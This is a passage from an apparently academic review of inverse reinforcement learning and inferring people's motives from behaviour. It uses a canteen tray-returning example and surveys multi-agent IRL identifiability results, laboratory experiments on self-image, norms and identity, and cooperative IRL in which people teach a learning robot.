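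Each assumption rules out an explanation in advance. If rewards can depend only on effort and clean tables, the observer can never infer a concern for self-image. If people mostly choose the better action, then returning the tray must be better for these diners in the full room and worse in the empty one, which rules out the error view before anyone has checked whether diners overrate the risk of a scolding. A weaker assumption could allow for some biases, but the observer would have to specify which ones. Excluding the absurd pairs one by one wouldn't be enough either, because near copies would remain, such as a planner that responds to rewards only on Mondays.

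Other kinds of evidence also need assumptions. The observer could ask diners why they return their trays, but their answers are also behaviour, and using them means assuming that people usually know their motives and report them honestly. Looking inside the brain may not remove the need for assumptions either. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a complete model of the brain wouldn't help without a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

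People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would be enough to infer what someone wants. A machine could adopt the same assumptions, but it would also adopt any that are specific to one culture. Observers from different cultures might disagree, for example, about whether the Awá's warm arrows are wasted effort or good conduct.

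### What one equilibrium leaves open

If the observer assumes that diners choose sensibly, given what they want and what others do, the planner is fixed, but the game adds a new ambiguity. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the feasible reward set, which contains every combination of rewards under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium.

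They use the stag hunt to show how large this set of feasible payoffs is. Two hunters each go after a stag or a hare, and catching the stag takes both of them, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If the observer sees both hunt stag, the observer can infer only that neither would do better by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. Their payoffs in other cases could be anything. Some feasible payoffs make stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, so the hare equilibrium disappears. Others create new equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare.

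The tidy canteen, where everybody returns their trays, has the same problem. The 3 units that a diner would lose by leaving a tray could come from the others' reproaches, as before, or from the diner's own hatred of leaving a mess. Returning the tray is an equilibrium under both explanations, but if everyone else stopped, a diner who feared reproaches would stop too, while one who hated leaving a mess would carry on.

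Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the rewards to fit *every* equilibrium of the real game. This would shrink the set, but the observer usually sees only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general. They therefore turn to quantal response equilibrium, where players make Boltzmann errors and the exact frequency of each action reveals something about its value. For a single round, the relation is:

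average payoff of action a = (1/β) × ln(probability of a) + constant

Because the average is over what the other players do, an observer can't tell from the return rate alone how likely a reaction is or how bad it is. If people have no liking for returning trays, an 80% return rate in the full room implies that they lose 3.39 units on average by leaving one. That loss could come from a 34% chance of a scolding that takes away 10 units, or from a cold look that every offender gets and that takes away 3.39.

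Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on this kind of equilibrium being unique, but in games like the canteen it is unique only when choices contain enough error. Suppose the sanction is 4 units multiplied by the share of other diners who return their trays. At β = 1, the only equilibrium return rate is 50%. At β = 2, both 98% and 2% are stable equilibria, so the observer again sees only one of several equilibria.

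### When there are enough equations

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked out when quantal responses fully determine the payoffs in two-player zero-sum games. Each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, and the observer has to find the weights. For each player, comparing each other action with a reference action gives one linear equation in the weights, so players with m and n actions give m + n − 2 equations in total.

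The weights are unique if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank d, meaning that it contains d equations, none of which can be derived from the others. If one player has three actions and the other has four, for example, the observer can recover at most five weights. When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit.

Freihaut and Ramponi reach a similar result for games of pure conflict. They assume that each payoff is the sum of a term for one player's action and a term for the other's, so the reward can be recovered up to a constant. But a canteen is not a game of pure conflict, since everyone may prefer clean tables. The assumption would also exclude the strategic view altogether, because a sanction depends on the combination of one diner leaving a tray and another objecting, which separate terms for each person can't represent.

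Liao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows β, which measures how reliably the players choose. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* drops this assumption and shows that the observer then can't tell a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake, because doubling all the payoffs and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. The observer can recover both the payoffs and β if and only if three conditions hold: the overall size of the weights is known, the rank is high enough, and the players don't choose completely at random. An observer who is wrong about the overall size still recovers the weights in the right proportions.

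The tray figures so far all assume that β is 1. If it were 2, the motive for returning a tray would be 2.69 units in the full room and 1.58 in the empty one, and the gap would be 1.12 instead of 2.23. The observer can test which value is right by changing the effort by a known amount. Moving the rack to make the walk 50% longer adds 1 unit of effort. In the full room, the return rate should then fall from 80% to 60% if β is 1, and to 35% if β is 2.

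### Knowing enough to act

An observer may not need the exact reward. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) require only that decisions based on the inferred reward turn out nearly as well as decisions based on the true one. In their model, a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with some Boltzmann error. The leader might be a wildlife agency planning patrols, and the follower a poacher.

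Watching alone is sometimes not enough to achieve even this weaker aim. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, seeing the follower respond to a single fixed policy can't guarantee a good decision, however many responses the leader sees. They propose that the leader vary the policy in ways that reveal what matters for the decision. The leader's expected loss then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases.

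A canteen manager deciding whether the night shift, when people eat alone, needs a cleaner is in the leader's position. If the manager has only ever watched the full room, a liking of 3.39 fits as well as a liking of 1.15 plus an audience effect of 2.23, but the two imply that lone diners will return 80% and 30% of their trays, respectively. Another year of watching the full room won't help the manager choose between these forecasts, but a few weeks of watching the night shift will. The manager can then plan the cleaning without knowing why lone diners return their trays. The reason matters again if the manager is considering a change that would affect one motive and not another, such as a sign saying that staff will clear the tables.

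### Changing the company

Villin and Dimitrakakis show how changing the people an agent interacts with can separate what the agent wants for itself from its concern for others. In a group of n agents, the total reward of agent i is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ / (n − 1) × Σ rₖ

Here rᵢ is the agent's own ("intrinsic") reward, and the sum is over everyone else's intrinsic rewards. The altruism level λᵢ is 0 for an egoist and 1 for someone who cares as much about the others' average reward as about their own. An agent with λᵢ = −1 wants to harm others as much as to help itself. If everyone has λ = −1, the game is pure conflict, and if everyone has λ = n − 1, they all share the same goal.

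The model assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is more plausible for old colleagues than for strangers. It also assumes that an agent's λ doesn't depend on who else is present, so it can't represent people who are kind only to their friends.

Observing one group isn't enough to identify these quantities. Even if the observer knows every λ, potential-based shaping leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous, as it does for a single agent. If λ is unknown, the observer may also be unable to tell it apart from a taste for the action. Suppose a lone diner's motive for returning a tray is worth 1.15 units, and returning it saves the cleaner 2 units of work. The diner may enjoy returning trays and have λ = 0, or may not enjoy it and have λ = 0.58. If a cleaner with a bad back takes over and each tray is 4 units of work for them, a diner with the taste will still return 30%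 of trays, but an altruistic diner will return 58%.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove more generally that if each agent appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, the observer can recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. In one group, adjusting an agent's intrinsic reward could make a false λ fit the behaviour, but the same adjustment won't work in a group with different members. Regrouping also removes the ambiguity from shaping, because the other members respond differently and so change what an agent's actions lead to. One extra agent is enough to form the groups. For example, three people can form three pairs, with each person in two of them.

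The theorem assumes that the observer sees exact quantal response equilibria. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods for limited data. The direct method assumes the agents play such an equilibrium and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be under each possible reward. The policy-first method estimates the agents' policies, then gives more weight to rewards under which each policy is close to a Boltzmann response to the others. It is much quicker because it does not compute an equilibrium.

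They tested both on random three-player games with 512 states, using four agents and 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. All methods had the same number of recordings, whether these came from one group or were split among four. The table gives the error in the inferred altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 0.024 | 0.352 |
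| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

Regrouping cut the policy-first method's error by more than 90%, but the direct method did well with only one group. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about what behaviour can determine without further assumptions. The direct method also used prior beliefs about the rewards and a correct model of how the simulated agents chose, which probably explain much of its success. It was less robust in four-player games, where its performance fell as the number of recordings rose. The comparison didn't include versions of the two older methods that could combine groups, so we can't tell from their scores how well they would do with the same information.

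The second test was a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two of three simulated chefs worked each shift. One chef got a reward for delivering meals, one for cooking them and one for both. All three were egoistic or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set anywhere from −8 to 8.

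With recordings from all three pairs, the policy-first method's partner behaved almost as if it knew the true rewards, although the recordings included no altruistic chefs. The average error in how well the remaining chef did was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the recordings came from one pair and 0.450 for MAMQL. Raising the MAMQL partner's altruism setting did not help the chef and sometimes made it do worse, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of the chef's rewards.

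These results come from simulated agents that fit the altruism model exactly. A single λ can't describe a diner who is considerate only when others are watching. If regrouping changes this diner's behaviour because the new neighbours are stricter, an observer using the model will attribute the change to the neighbours' rewards or the diner's altruism, since the model has no term for reputation or rules.

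### How much variation is enough

An observer learns different things about a player's payoffs when other players change their behaviour than when actions change their consequences. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) uses the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The firm weighs today's profit and the value of being in the market tomorrow, both of which depend on what a rival is likely to do. Seeing the rival follow different policies helps the observer work out how the firm's profit depends on the rival. To separate today's profit from tomorrow's, the observer may also need to see markets in which the same actions have different consequences.

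In the canteen, stricter neighbours are a change in other people's policy, while moving the rack to the street door changes what returning a tray leads to. If payoffs can depend on the other players' actions in any way at all, the observer needs at least two sets of consequences. The number of different policies needed is at least

(MK − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up,

where M is the number of states and K is the number of independent features through which the others' actions can affect the payoff. With two states and two features, the observer must see three policies. More variation in consequences can't make up for too few policies.

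Meeting these conditions makes the payoffs identifiable in principle, but Liu and Lin warn that they may still be hard to measure. Three rivals who enter a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies, but the policies are so similar that comparing them reveals almost nothing. If the policies differ by a tenth as much, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure an effect that depends on one rival, and about 10,000 times as much to measure one that depends on two rivals jointly.

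In the tray example, with 100 meals in each room, the audience effect of 2.23 has a standard error of about 0.33, easily small enough to show that the effect is real. If the difference in crowding between the two rooms were a tenth as large, the observer would need roughly 10,000 meals in each to estimate the effect with the same precision. A reproach that happens only when two particular colleagues are both present would be even harder to measure.

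Liu and Lin checked how serious this problem is with data on American and Southwest airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarters they examined, so they could rarely observe how American behaves without it. Some effects of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs were not identifiable at all. Among the identifiable effects, the best-measured one had a range of plausible values 52.7 units wide, nearly six times the range of the observed behaviour. Narrowing it to the range of the observed behaviour would take about 35 times as much information.

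### Splitting the remaining 1.15

In the full canteen room, the audience effect and everything else add up to 3.39, while in the empty room everything else alone comes to 1.15. If the same kinds of diner use both rooms and effort is the same in each, the audience effect is 2.23.

Behaviour in the two rooms can't show how much of the remaining 1.15 comes from a taste for returning trays, an internalised rule or a concern for self-image, because each of these would be present in both rooms. Their columns in the matrix of equations are identical, so observing more meals in the same two rooms will never separate them. The audience effect may also combine several motives, such as fear of sanctions, concern for social image and a rule that has more force in company.

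To split the remainder, the observer has to change something that affects only some of its parts. Suppose lone diners return 22% of trays when they have an excuse, so that leaving a tray doesn't reflect on their character, and 15% when a sign says that staff will clear the tables. At β = 1, the motives left in these two conditions are worth 0.73 and 0.27 units. If the excuse removes only self-image, self-image is worth 0.42. If the sign removes both the rule and any reflection on the diner's character, it leaves only a taste worth 0.27, and the rule is worth the other 0.47.

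But perhaps the sign removes only the rule, and diners still think better of themselves for returning a tray. The same return rates then imply that the rule is worth 0.89 units and that diners slightly dislike returning trays, by 0.15 units. The observer has enough equations, but the answer depends on an assumption about what the sign means to people, which the observer can't confirm from the return rates.

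The table applies this approach to six changes. The theorem of Villin and Dimitrakakis covers the change of partner, and the other forecasts come from applying the models in the earlier sections to the canteen. Each row compares diners who have only one of the two motives, and assumes that the change affects nothing else. None of the changes tests the error view directly, because a suitable bias could produce any of these responses. To test it, the observer has to correct the diners' beliefs or give them time to learn.

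| What changes | In the canteen | Explanations it separates | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Diners eat alone, unseen | Sanctions and self-image | With sanctions alone, returns fall to about 12%; with self-image, they stay higher |
| Partner | The new cleaner finds trays harder work | Concern for the cleaner and a taste for the act | Concern raises returns; a taste leaves them unchanged |
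| Menu | Diners can also leave trays on the floor | A fixed taste and manners that depend on the alternatives | With a taste, the ratio of returned trays to trays left on tables stays the same; with manners, it may fall because the table now seems acceptable |
| Excuse | Staff say the rack may be full, and nobody has to check | Self-image and commitment | Diners protecting their self-image accept the excuse; committed diners go and look |
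| Rule | A sign says staff will clear the tables | A shared rule and a taste | Without the rule, returns fall to about 12%; a taste leaves them unchanged |
| End of the relationship | It is the diner's last day at work | Remembered slights and a shared rule | If slights explain the gap between the rooms, full-room returns fall from 80% to about 30%; with a rule, they stay at 80% |

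## What experiments on people show

Changing one motive at a time is hard in a real canteen, but in a laboratory, experimenters can hide a choice from other people, supply an excuse or state a rule while keeping the money at stake the same. Their standard tool is the dictator game, in which one of two players decides how much money each gets and the other has no say.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. For some, taking the $6 left the other player with $1 instead of $5, and 74% took the $5. For others, there was an even chance that taking the $6 was also better for the other player, and they could find out by clicking a button, free of charge. Only 56% clicked, and 87% of those who didn't took the $6.

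In *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of research on such motives, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) explain this as a way to act selfishly without feeling selfish. A player who wanted the other player to get the extra $4 would click, because clicking is free and might change the decision. A player who suspects they would take the $6 anyway can protect their self-image by not finding out how that affects the other player.

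The original figures are weak evidence for this. Suppose dictators value each dollar for the other player at w dollars of their own, and choose with β = 1 per dollar. Fitting the 74% gives 4w − 1 = ln(0.74 / 0.26), so w is 0.51. Clicking then improves the expected result by only 0.52 units, and a dictator with no concern for self-image would click about 63% of the time. Those who don't click would take the $6 in 73% of cases. Only 32 dictators faced the choice about information, so the observed 56% and 87% are not far from what random error would produce.

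Vu and colleagues combined 22 studies, with 6,531 participants, and found that on average 40% avoided learning how their choices would affect others. Larson and Capra (2009) found that 53% still avoided this information when the experimenters couldn't link choices to participants, so fear of the experimenter's opinion is not the main reason people avoid it.

Exley and Kessler (2023) found that 62% to 73% of participants avoided the information in the original version. Boltzmann error can't produce such a majority when the information is free and useful. To test self-image directly, they also ran a placebo version, in which a third person received the dictator's payoff and ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice. Fewer people avoided the information there, but many still did. Exley and Kessler attribute only 19% to 34% of the avoidance to self-image. Inattention may explain much of the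 rest, because people who did nothing stayed ignorant.

Grossman (2014) found that people almost stopped avoiding information when they had to choose ignorance actively. Bénabou and Henkel argue that an active refusal is harder to reconcile with a good self-image. But having to click would also make inattentive people pay attention.

People can also use risk as an excuse not to give. In an experiment by Exley (2016), people treated risk the same way whether all the money was for themselves or all of it was for charity. They became more averse to risk when choosing between safe money for themselves and a risky donation, and less averse when the donation was safe and their own money was risky. An observer who inferred a single attitude to risk from the first two conditions would mispredict people's choices in the other two.

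### Hiding behind chance

Ignorance may help people think well of themselves, but Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, gave dictators a way to protect what others thought of them. Chance sometimes overrode the dictator's decision and gave the recipient little or nothing. The recipient saw the amount but not whether the dictator had chosen it. As an override became more likely, fewer dictators divided the money equally and more gave exactly what chance would have given. They tended to match that amount even when it was slightly above zero, although a dictator who wanted only money would have given nothing.

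The signalling model of the canteen shows why this works. Suppose half the diners are caring, only caring diners return trays, and staff accidentally put half the returned trays back on the tables. A third of the trays on the tables then belong to caring diners, so an abandoned tray no longer proves indifference. The social image gained by returning a tray falls from λ to λ/3. Diners still know what they did, so the mix-up doesn't affect their self-image. If returns fall sharply, the diners were mostly concerned with what others thought.

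### Looking rich and feeling rich

To compare the two kinds of image directly, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, ran five survey experiments with 4,934 people in the United States. In the main one, participants compared imaginary situations that differed in their own income Y, the average income in the country Ȳ, and what other people believed their income to be, Ŷ. Prices and jobs stayed the same. The estimated utility function was

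U = 0.645 log Y − 0.055 log(Y / Ȳ) + 0.153 log(Ŷ / Ȳ)

The first term is the value of having more to spend, the second is the value of actually being richer than other people, which Bottan and colleagues call self-image, and the third is the value of looking richer, or social image. People would give up about 0.24% of their consumption to look 1% richer. The weight on self-image was indistinguishable from zero, and even at the top of its 90% confidence interval, self-image would be only 19.3% as important as social image.

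The estimate for self-image is indirect. If average income falls by 1%, a person becomes richer relative to others and also looks richer to them. Social image alone would make that worth 0.153 on this scale, but people valued it at only 0.097, and this shortfall produces the negative weight on self-image. Anything else that makes poorer neighbours unattractive, such as worse public services, would also produce a shortfall. Bottan and colleagues acknowledge that such concerns work in the opposite direction to self-image.

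The result also depends on how Bottan and colleagues asked the question. In the main experiment they used Krupka and Weber's method for measuring norms, and paid people for correctly predicting the most common answer. When they asked people what they themselves preferred, the result reversed, and people on average said they wanted to look *poorer*. Bottan and colleagues think people were reluctant to seem vain. Bénabou and Henkel warn that if people think others are vainer than themselves, they will predict vain answers, and the prediction method will overstate how much people care about their image.

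About 69% of participants preferred to look richer and 31% to look poorer, a split that an average would hide. How much people care about their image also depends on the domain. They would give up 0.95 points of their actual grade average to have others think it was one point higher, but only 0.14 points of their car's safety rating for a similar improvement in its reputation.

The weights fitted earlier for the canteen were 0.82 for self-image and about 7.4 for the additional concern about image when other people are present, so the first is 11% of the second. That is within the limit Bottan and colleagues found, but it is only a loose check, because enjoying being richer than one's neighbours is different from wanting to be a considerate person.

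### Detecting self-image in private

Because social image is so strong, researchers who want to show that self-image exists have to rule out social image. Bénabou and Henkel describe several strategies. One is to look for asymmetry, because ordinary confusion should produce errors in both directions. Carlson and colleagues (2020) found that dictators in the dictator game later remembered giving more than they had, but their memories were not biased when a computer had made the choice for them. The computer condition is a placebo, which is another common strategy.

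Researchers can also make a choice private and see whether people still give up money. Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) offered men in Pakistan a bonus of about a fifth of a day's wage for anonymously ticking a box expressing gratitude to the US government. Between a quarter and a third refused. Fewer refused when their answers were public, so doubts about anonymity don't explain the refusals.

In a similar experiment, 40% of a sample of German students refused to click on a statement that they supported the destruction of the environment. Their choice was anonymous, and they understood that the only effect of clicking would be a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Concern for results can't explain the refusals, since refusing helped nobody. Self-image could explain them, but so could Nozick's symbolic utility, because clicking would express something the students rejected even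 if they learned nothing about themselves from it.

Other experiments change self-image, or the meaning of an act, but keep the payoffs the same. Falk (2021) offered people money for giving a stranger a painful but harmless electric shock. They accepted less often when they could see themselves in a mirror or on live video. Henkel and Zimpelmann (2025) told people how much some stockholders and non-stockholders gave to charity. The less generous the stockholders seemed by comparison, the less likely people were to invest in stocks themselves.

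All these experiments can go wrong if participants are confused or guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Confusion is common even in simple games. In one study, 22% of participants misunderstood important aspects of the dictator game. Placebos help because people should be equally confused in both versions. To deal with guessing, researchers can make choices untraceable or contact people again later with a survey that seems unrelated. They can also tell some participants what result the researchers expect. Schneider (2022) did this in a study of consumer choices, and it made no difference.

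Some direct tests of self-signalling have found no clear effect. If people give partly to show themselves that they are generous, they should be more generous when their choice has only a one-in-three chance of taking effect, because giving then costs them less on average. Grossman (2015) found a slight increase that was not statistically significant. Van der Weele and von Siemens (2020) gave people a bracelet that would remind them of a donation decision, and it didn't make them more generous. The evidence that people protect their self-image is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so through the reasoning in Bodner and Prelec's model.

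### Measuring a rule separately from behaviour

A rule fitted to the same behaviour it is meant to explain can't fail. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, avoided this by measuring the rule first. They asked people how socially appropriate each action in a dictator game was and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. This rewards people for reporting the standard they think others share instead of their private opinion. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to explain other people's choices with

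U(a) = V(money from a) + γN(a)

where N(a) is the appropriateness of action a and γ is the weight people give it. They compared two games that allowed the same final divisions of money, but one presented the dictator's choice as giving and the other made it possible to take. The ratings differed between the games, and behaviour differed in the same direction. A reward that depends only on who ends up with what can't explain that.

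An observer could do the same in the canteen. Suppose diners rate each action on a scale from −1 to 1. In the full room, they rate returning a tray at 0.9 and leaving it at −0.8. In the empty room, they rate returning it at 0.7 and leaving it at 0.1. With β = 1 and γ = 2, the model then predicts return rates of 80% in the full room and 31% in the empty one. γ is now the only free parameter, so a single value has to fit the return rates in both rooms.

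The weight γ varies between people. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, measured it in a task where following a rule helped nobody. Participants moved a figure across a screen past several red lights. The experimenters told them the rule was to wait for green, but waiting reduced their earnings. People who waited longer tended to behave more cooperatively in separate social games. This suggests that some apparent generosity is rule-following, though a wish to please the experimenter could also explain both the waiting and the cooperation.

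Die-roll experiments test whether people are honest when nobody can catch them lying. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) asked people to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. From the distribution of reports, they estimated that about 39% were honest and 22% lied to get the maximum. A review of 90 such experiments in 47 countries found that people gave up 38% of the maximum payment on average, compared with the 50% they would give up in the original game if everyone were honest. Le Maux and colleagues (2021) found that people's honesty changed when they learned how others had behaved, even though nobody could check their reports. This is consistent with people following a shared rule, but also with self-signalling, because what a lie reveals about someone depends on how many other people lie.

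### Betting against one's own team

Football fans can profit from their own team's defeat by betting on the other side. In *The Price of Identity*, Donkor, Götte and colleagues (2023) used football bets to separate mistaken beliefs from preferences. They ran field experiments in Kenya and the UK with people who supported, disliked or were neutral towards the teams playing, and varied how much they could win.

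Fans overestimated the chances of results that suited their identity by 10% to 18%, and bet 20% more of their budget on teams they favoured than on neutral ones. According to the fitted model, overoptimism explains 30% to 44% of this gap. An aversion to betting against their own team explains the rest, and is equivalent to undervaluing the winnings by 17% to 27%. *Identity and Economic Incentives*, an earlier summary by Dimant, Donkor and colleagues, gives a similar range of 16% to 26%.

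Suppose a £1 ticket pays £2.20 if the home team loses, and the true chance of a loss is 50%, so the ticket is worth £1.10 on average. One home fan thinks the chance is only 40% and values the ticket at £0.88. Another knows the true chance but undervalues the winnings by 22%, and so values the ticket at £0.86. Both refuse it. Telling them the true chance would change only the first fan's decision. An observer who sees only the refusals can't tell the two fans apart, so the researchers needed to measure beliefs as well as bets.

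This works only if fans report what they believe. A fan who says "we'll win" out of loyalty is expressing a preference, but the model will count it as an error. The aversion to disloyal winnings was also stronger when the fan's team was playing badly, according to UniDistance Suisse, one of the universities involved. A fixed aversion wouldn't change with the team's form. Donkor and colleagues interpret the change as a response to a threatened identity.

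### Two groups in one kitchen

IRL researchers have begun to work with this kind of data. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to the behaviour of 300 US adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant played a cooking game with one other player, and each player earned points by making onion soup. In the first round, the participant had onions close by, while the other player had to walk much further for them. The participant could pass onions across a counter, but this took time. Participants didn't know that the other player was a computer program. It signalled for help whenever it walked past the counter empty-handed.

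Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. Women made up 78% of the White group but 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women. The difference remained after controlling for gender, age and politics. Participants also lost no money by sharing, because their pay didn't depend on their scores.

Oliveira and colleagues applied a version of maximum entropy IRL in which a neural network assigns a reward to each state of the game based on 18 numbers, such as the player's position and whether there is an onion on the counter. The records covered 2,958 onion deliveries, 476 of them to the other player. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the inferred value of the other player having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

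The agents' difference in generosity carried over to new settings. In six altered kitchens, the reward learned from Latino participants still favoured sharing more than the reward learned from White participants did. Oliveira and colleagues then relabelled "onion" by hand as "resource" and used the rewards in a task about donating money, where the agent trained on Latino data again gave more. But no people played in the altered kitchens or did the donation task, so the study doesn't show whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way.

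It also doesn't establish what the 0.27 measures. Participants may have cared about the other player's score, thought the kitchen was unfair, followed a rule about answering requests for help, or wanted to look kind to someone they thought was a person. A plain reward model represents all of these motives with the same number, even though they would lead to different behaviour if the program stopped asking for help or participants learned that it was a program.

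In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where the program helped only some of them. When they returned to the easy side for the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first, while the others didn't. Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on the first round, and a fixed reward learned from that round predicts no change. The participants who shared more probably weren't trying to earn favours, since no rounds remained. They may have felt they owed a favour, concluded that sharing was the custom, or learned how useful it was.

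### How the five views fare

No single view explains all of these results. In the table, a result counts against a view if the view would not predict it unless another motive were added.

| Result | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid free information about harm | Self-image for a minority of cases, error for many others | Commitment, since a committed person would check |
| Dictators give less when chance can take the blame | Concern for what others think, and so the strategic view if reputation brings later benefits | Self-image or commitment as the only motive |
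| Choices follow separately measured norms | Shared rules | Fixed tastes over outcomes |
| People value looking rich far more than being richer | Social image | Self-image, at least where wealth is concerned |
| People refuse money or a donation in private | Self-image, commitment or symbolic utility | The strategic view |
| Fans avoid betting against their team | Error for 30–44% of the gap, identity for the rest | Error as the full explanation |
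| People who receive help share more afterwards | Shared rules, or a felt debt | A fixed taste for sharing |

The experiments are least fair to the strategic view because experimenters deliberately remove reputation and repeated contact. Whatever they observe must then come from other motives. Finding these motives in a laboratory doesn't show that they outweigh sanctions in an office where colleagues meet every day. Commitment is hard to isolate because most private refusals could also protect self-image. The most direct evidence for commitment is van Leeuwen and Alger's positive estimate of κ.

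Few experiments on self-image have been done in the field, as Bénabou and Henkel acknowledge, partly because it is harder to exclude other motives there. Some findings also hold outside the laboratory. The cinema offers produced a similar pattern among ordinary customers buying in private. Opera customers booking tickets online donated less when they could ignore an appeal than when they had to tick a box to decline it. Tonke (2025) found that telling people that responsible citizens pay their utility bills raised payments during the three-month campaign and for eight months afterward.

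These are average effects, but a machine that serves one person needs an estimate of that person's motives. Almost all the self-image experiments compare groups rather than individuals. When Buser and colleagues (2018) gave the same people three different intelligence tests, those who discounted bad news about one result did not reliably do so for another. Context can also change the behaviour of a whole group. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a learner estimates how much weight someone puts on self-image or rules in one game, that estimate is therefore only a starting guess about how the same person will behave in another situation.

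## When people know that a machine is learning from them

So far the diners have ignored the observer. If they know that a machine is learning from them, they can also act to influence what the machine does later. A diner who wants good service has a reason to make their wishes obvious. A diner who wants to look considerate, or wants the manager to hire a cleaner, has a reason to misrepresent them.

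### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the cooperative case as a Markov game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward by watching the person, but it doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

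In one example, a person needs office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to them and each staple 1 − θ. The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot using ordinary IRL would infer from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, estimate it as 0.25, the average over that range, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they like both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own choice and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

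Counting both stages, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore at least as good as two staples when θ is at least 41/92 (about 0.45). By symmetry, it is at least as good as two of the other item when θ is at most 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert working alone would have no reason to make one of each unless θ was exactly 0.5. Making one of each works as a lesson, but a robot that takes the choice literally will conclude that the person has no preference, and will mispredict what they make when nobody is learning.

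Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose a path to teach the robot visited other good spots too, and the robot inferred the reward more accurately. The robot used maximum entropy IRL in both cases, so teaching can help even when the learning algorithm doesn't account for it.

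### Expecting to be taught

A robot can learn more from the same action if it assumes the person is trying to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the person chooses with Boltzmann error, but makes the value of each action depend on what the robot currently believes. An action is worth more if it will lead the robot to help in the right way. The robot takes this into account when it uses Bayes' theorem to infer what the person wants. Since the person's choices and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, the solution is a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that are mutually consistent.

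In one simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot has inferred that they want salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot designed to expect teaching infers that someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach, and switches to soup. A robot using standard IRL doesn't work out the recipe. With four possible recipes and β = 5, a person who taught and a robot that expected teaching made the right meal 97% of the time. The rate was 46% when the person ignored what the robot might infer and the robot used standard IRL. At β = 1, the rates were 29% and 24%. The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed, which real cooks may not do.

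*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a much faster way to solve such games that doesn't assume the person is perfectly rational. Teaching also emerged in the larger problems.

But Fisac and colleagues point out that there may be more than one solution. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button for a red one, or the reverse, and either code works if both players use it. Similarly, someone could push a tray to the edge of the table to mean "take this" or "I'm coming back", and a robot clearing tables can't tell which from the payoffs.

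### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to assume that someone is teaching when they are only doing a task, or to take a teacher's actions literally. In their example, a robot starts with the information that it may use the pavement and must infer from a person's route whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses each route half the time, because the routes are equally good, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

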